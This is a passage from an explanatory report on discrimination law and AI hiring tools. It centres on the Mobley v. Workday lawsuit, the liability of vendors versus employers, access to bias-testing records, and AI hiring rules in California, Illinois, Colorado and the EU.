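The law on age discrimination is less settled. In March 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, but two federal appeals courts have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). Those courts cover six states, including Illinois, Florida and Georgia.

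Disparate-impact rules could also face a constitutional challenge. Scalia warned in *Ricci* that the Court would one day have to decide whether these rules, which can push employers to consider race, are compatible with equal protection. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), argues that the Court is getting closer to having to decide this, although it also interprets the *Ames* decision as reaffirming the existing doctrine.

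### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let his disparate-impact claims proceed. Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that the software could infer his race from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his age from his graduation in 1995. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects does not establish intent.

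Three more applicants have since joined the case. On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of their new claims, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The table shows where the main claims stood in July 2026.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact on applicants aged 40 or over | Proceeding as a provisional group action |
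| Disparate impact on Black applicants | Proceeding |
| Discrimination against women | Proceeding |
| Disability, including the use of medical leave as a proxy | Proceeding |
| Discrimination under California law | Proceeding, even for applicants outside California |
| Disparate impact on Asian American applicants | Dismissed because the plaintiffs had no permission to add it |
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed in 2024, but could return if evidence emerges |

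These rulings decide only which claims can go forward. No court has found that Workday's tools are biased, and the company says the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". The court provisionally approved a group that older applicants can choose to join for the age claim, but it had not certified a class for the other claims. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling early, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

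### The vendor or the employer

The 2024 order says employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring. It also holds that a vendor can be liable as the employer's "agent" if its software helps decide whom to reject.

The order contrasts this with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker isn't responsible, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. A prompted language model can be used in either way. If Northgate writes "reject anyone who graduated before 1993", the model applies Northgate's rule much as a spreadsheet would, and Northgate is the obvious defendant. If Northgate asks for the best payroll analysts and a vendor's screening product marks down older ones, the product takes part in the decision, and both Northgate and the vendor could be liable. The order doesn't address a developer such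 as OpenAI or Anthropic that sells a general-purpose model but doesn't help set up the screening.

Workday told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". This defense implies that the customers are responsible for the results. It may not protect Workday in California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under the June ruling, a vendor there is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

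The court let applicants bring their age-discrimination claims against Workday as a group, even though each employer may have used the AI features differently, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Once both sides have gathered evidence, Workday can argue again that these differences should prevent a group case. If customers' settings turn out to explain most of the differences in outcomes, applicants may have to sue employers one at a time.

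### Testing and records

Applicants may not be able to see a vendor's bias tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (2026) that she also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, since Workday doesn't control it. Anyone seeking that data may have to get it from the employers. For a model configured by prompt, useful records would include every version of the prompt, the model version and the dates each was used, because without them nobody can reconstruct why an applicant was rejected.

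California regulators also apply existing discrimination law in full to automated hiring, and lawmakers there are considering further testing requirements, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). California regulations in force since October 2025 require employers to keep data from these systems for four years and make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. An employer that wants credit for its tests would probably have to disclose them, which is a reason not to route all testing through lawyers.

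Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected trait. Telling the model to prefer applicants from certain ZIP codes would therefore be an obvious risk. Employers must also tell applicants that they use AI, but the law doesn't require a bias audit.

Colorado's 2024 law requires employers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, and calls for regular impact assessments. Its start date moved from February to the end of June 2026. Employers should check for later amendments before relying on the original text.

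The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. Employers would have to monitor their screening systems and keep the logs for at least six months. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a résumé screener gives it a high-risk purpose, and so may also take on the heavier duties of a developer, including a formal assessment of the system. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so the start date also needs checking.
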